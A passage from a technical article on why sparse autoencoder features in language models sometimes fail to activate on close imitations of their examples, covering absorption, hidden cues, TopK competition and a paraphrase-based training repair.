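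A feature can therefore have a good interpretability score and still have low sensitivity. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between the two was only 0.24. Most features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores looked interpretable when the team read their examples, so some of the disagreement comes from errors in the automatic test.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained when the team adjusted for how often features activate.

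### Features that fail on their own shortened examples

These averages leave out more than half of the features. The team excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, and any that activated on less than 90% of its own snippets once the surrounding text was removed. With 15 snippets, a feature had to activate on at least 14. The second condition alone removed 51% of the features tested in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones.

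The condition makes sense because a feature that needs a paragraph of context can't respond to an imitation of a 21-token snippet. But it also means the results mostly describe fairly common features that need little context. The effect of the exclusions is clearest in a second collection, which has seven SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B. The last row averages the seven designs.

| Features in dictionary | Excluded | Average sensitivity before exclusions | Average sensitivity after |
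|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.984 |
| About 16,000 | 29% | 0.88 | 0.982 |
| About 65,000 | 39% | 0.83 | 0.981 |

Before the exclusions, average sensitivity fell by nine points as the dictionaries grew, but afterwards it barely changed. In this collection, then, the fall came mostly from the wider dictionaries having more features that failed on their own shortened examples. Some of those features may need a longer context. Others may have been only just active in the original passage, so any change could turn them off.

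The decline in the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries is harder to explain this way, because it remained after the exclusions and when the team tried stricter and looser limits. Comparing the imitations with the shortened originals might be a fairer measure for all the dictionaries. If a feature activates on 60% of its own snippets and 57% of the imitations, the imitations are almost as good as real text, and the main problem is the missing context.

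### A blind check of the silent texts

A low score is informative only if the generated text resembles the examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with the corpus examples for a feature, without telling them where each text came from. All the features had high interpretability scores. The texts were 62 that the writer model had produced for the feature but that failed to activate it, 24 real examples, and 16 written for unrelated features.

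The annotators judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. They rated only one failed text unrelated. The controls also worked, since the annotators rated 96% of the real examples indistinguishable or closely related, and all the texts for other features weakly related or unrelated.

So poor imitation can't explain most of the failures, at least by human standards. But with so few texts, the four-point difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about nine points, so the true gap could be larger. At least one author also helped annotate the texts, although the blind design limits how much bias this could introduce.

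Copying would make sensitivity look too high, so the team checked for it separately. They measured the longest run of tokens that two texts shared, counting only runs that ended at the activating token.

| Texts compared | Share 2 or more tokens | Share 5 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two corpus examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| A generated text and a corpus example | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

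The writer model rarely copied long phrases, although its texts were somewhat more alike than the corpus examples were. But two texts can be close without sharing a phrase. For example, one feature in the paper's appendix activates on "resource", mostly in programming. One corpus example is a question about "JavaScript's resource folder" that mentions a web application built with Wicket. The writer model produced a question about "the resource directory in a Python Flask application". This closely follows the corpus example, but the check finds no two-token overlap because the token just before "resource" differs.

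High sensitivity therefore means that a feature responds reliably to text very like its known examples. It gives little information about how the feature responds to less similar text on the same theme. Low sensitivity is more surprising, because the feature has failed to respond even in easy cases.

### When a narrower feature takes over

One cause of such failures is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to respond to tokens starting with S but does not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead.

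The "short" feature also carries the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found that turning it off reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than turning off any other feature did. After they removed the part of the "short" feature that pointed in the S direction, turning the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

Training encourages absorption because it rewards a dictionary for using little total activation. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{d}_S$ and $\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}$, and that its internal vector at the token "short" is their sum. An SAE can rebuild this vector in two ways:

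$$1\cdot\mathbf{d}_S + 1\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_S+\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first uses two features with a total activation of 2, and the second uses one merged feature with an activation of about 1.41. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the merged feature incurs a smaller activation penalty, so the S feature learns to stay off whenever the word is "short". The lower total is possible because "short" always starts with S. In a small artificial model, Chanin's team found absorption when one concept appeared only alongside another, but not when the concepts appeared independently.

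They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer features active at a time. Both patterns match the sensitivity results, since Tian's team found lower sensitivity in the same two kinds of dictionary.

Absorption probably explains moderate sensitivity better than very low sensitivity. If "short" is the only absorbed word among ten generated texts, the S feature still scores 0.9. For a score near zero, narrower features would have to replace the general feature on almost all the generated texts, even though it activated on all 15 original examples.

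A researcher can check for absorption by listing the other features active at the silent trigger and looking for one whose direction partly matches the silent feature's. The match may be small. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, but the feature activated strongly enough to contribute about as much of that direction as the S feature usually does.

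If another feature activates on the relevant text that one feature misses, the dictionary still represents the concept, and testing the features together makes more sense than testing one alone. The Anthropic team on the Transformer Circuits Thread found a feature that activates near the word "brain", often where the main brain-science feature doesn't. But they couldn't account for all the relevant snippets with groups of interpretable features.

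### Badly drawn boundaries

A feature can also fail because the SAE never learned the concept accurately. This is hard to prove in a language model because nobody knows the correct list of concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial data from 16,384 known concepts. They trained SAEs on this data and measured how well each learned feature detected its closest concept using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

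The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained separately to detect each concept averaged 0.974, so the information was present in the data but the SAEs did not separate it properly. The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts, because dictionaries for real models are probably too small as well.

Errors in the dictionary are therefore a plausible explanation when a feature fails to activate, even if no single narrower feature activates in its place. The failure is only weak evidence that the language model did not represent the concept. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma, too, separately trained classifiers detected the letters better than any SAE feature did.

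### Cues that people miss

The feature may be working properly but responding to something that neither the writer model nor the annotators noticed. The GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "days of the week" preferred days that followed "on". An annotator who saw only examples such as "on Friday" could easily accept "Friday was busy" as the same kind of text. In the blind check, people saw no difference between the texts, but one would expect that result if the difference were hard to see.

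One such cue is the trigger's position in the text. About 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the intended trigger, while the corpus snippets had ten. Most of the texts with short openings still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with longer openings. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, three of them possibly because the generated texts began with the trigger.

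Small changes in wording can also affect whether a feature responds. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can turn off many features that were active on the noun alone. A reader would expect the noun's features to stay active and a few more to become active.

To look for a hidden cue, a researcher can swap the openings of a real example and an imitation that fails to activate the feature. If the imitation's trigger word activates the feature after the real opening, the cue is in that opening, and replacing its words one at a time should locate it. If the feature stays inactive, the problem is more likely the trigger word itself, as with "short".

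### Can features tell that a machine wrote the text?

Machine-written text might lack some property of the corpus that the feature depends on. SAE features carry information about authorship. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on unmodified Gemma Scope features to separate AI-written from human text. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on four test sets, where chance is 0.5.

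That classifier combined many features across whole documents, so it doesn't show that an individual feature, such as one for watermelons, would fail to activate on a machine-written sentence about watermelons. The sensitivity results suggest that it usually would activate, because most features activated on most of the generated texts. Machine authorship is therefore a poor general explanation for why a feature doesn't activate. It is more plausible for features that respond to typing errors, slang or broken formatting, which a writer model may clean up without being instructed to.

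No one seems to have sorted a large set of texts that failed to activate their feature by the cause of the failure. When an interpretable feature doesn't activate on close imitations of its examples, absorption and hidden cues seem more likely causes than machine authorship, and both are fairly easy to test for. Until someone sorts the failures, a low sensitivity score is better evidence that the feature's label will mislead people than that the feature is useless.

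### Competition for a fixed number of places

A TopK autoencoder, one of the designs that Tian's team tested, limits how many features can be active at once. It scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among those $k$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues traced low sensitivity to this limit in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026).

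Suppose that $k = 3$ and the four highest scores on a sentence are 9, 6, 4.1 and 4.0. The third feature is active. If the fourth feature's score rises to 4.2 on a paraphrase and the others stay the same, the third feature drops out, although its own score hasn't changed.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase sentences and measured how often a feature that was active on the original was still active on the paraphrase. People checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The team trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. These are the averages for features they called rare:

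| Value of $k$ | Sensitivity | Features in dictionary | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ lowered sensitivity by about 15 points, while dictionary size made little difference. Raising $k$ also made the SAEs better at reconstructing the model's internal vectors, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have preferred the SAEs with less sensitive features.

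Features with scores close to the cutoff were the most likely to stop activating on the paraphrase. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94% of activations disappeared, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it. A Gemma Scope SAE that has a learned threshold for each feature instead of a fixed $k$ showed the same pattern, with 62% and 1.5%. Recording how far each example is above the cutoff would therefore be a way to predict which features will fail on new text that takes little compute.

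### Why more active features helped in one study and hurt in another

Tian's team found the opposite trend. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity. Both results may be right, because Tian's team started mostly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang's counted every activation, however weak.

Raising $k$ without changing the dictionary keeps every previously active feature active and adds some weaker ones. Those weaker activations are more likely to disappear when the text is paraphrased, so the average falls even though no strong activation has become less reliable. Huang's team retrained the SAE for each $k$, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it could account for much of the drop.

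Competition may also matter less than the example with four scores suggests. The researchers note that when $k$ is large, the lowest score among the top $k$ is often negative. In that case, every feature with a positive score is in the top $k$, so a feature is inactive only if its own score is zero or below.

Unusually, the team also averaged the model's internal vectors over all the tokens in a passage before applying the SAE, which had been trained on individual tokens. If a feature scores 20 on one token and −1 on each of 39 others, its average score is −0.475, so the method would count it as inactive despite its strong activation on the one token. The results may therefore not apply to the usual question of whether a feature activates anywhere in a passage.

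"Rare" here describes features that activate on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, which ContextBench would have classed as high density for Gemma. In the largest dictionary with $k = 128$, about three quarters of the features that ever activated were too rare to include in the averages. Differences in scale may explain the disagreement about width, since Tian's largest dictionary was about 80 times the size of Huang's largest for GPT-2.

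Reducing $k$ isn't an obvious remedy either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs with too few active features mix concepts that tend to occur together. In one artificial model where 11 concepts were present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features learned no concepts cleanly, while one with 18 still learned many. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs already have too few active features.

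### A repair that also activates features on unrelated text

Huang and colleagues instead keep $k$ fixed and change the training. The program shows the SAE pairs of passages with the same meaning, $x$ and $x'$. For every feature $i$ that is active on $x$, it adds a penalty unless the feature's score on $x'$, written $a_i(x')$, is safely above the features that just missed the cutoff:

$$\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

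Here $B(x')$ is a kind of average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, weighted toward the higher ones. The required lead is $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The program averages the penalty over the active features and adds it to the usual training loss.

| Subject model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 0.585 | 0.707 |
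| GPT-2, new texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The repair worked on new texts for GPT-2 and barely changed how well the SAE rebuilt the model's internal vectors. It helped Qwen slightly and didn't help Gemma. The size of the GPT-2 gain is a little uncertain because the appendix also lists a starting sensitivity of 0.454, apparently for the same SAEs and test as the 0.585 figure.

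A control in the appendix raises a bigger doubt. The researchers also checked whether features that were active on one passage activated on a paraphrase of a different passage, which usually should not happen. Before the repair, the features activated on 69.0% of the true paraphrases and 45.2% of the unrelated ones. After it, they activated on 75.5% and 50.7%. Most of the increase therefore also appeared on unrelated text, and the gap between the two rates grew by only one point, from 23.8 to 24.8. The researchers say a separate audit found few false positives on unrelated text, but they give no figures for it.

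Some of the lost activations may not have needed repairing. In one pair, "transcends language" became "surpasses language barriers", and a feature stopped activating, as it should if it responds to the word "transcends". SAGE found many features that respond to particular words, such as "terrestrial", and training them to stay active when text is paraphrased would make them less specific. Tian's method handles these features better, because a writer model given 15 examples that all contain the same word will normally keep it.
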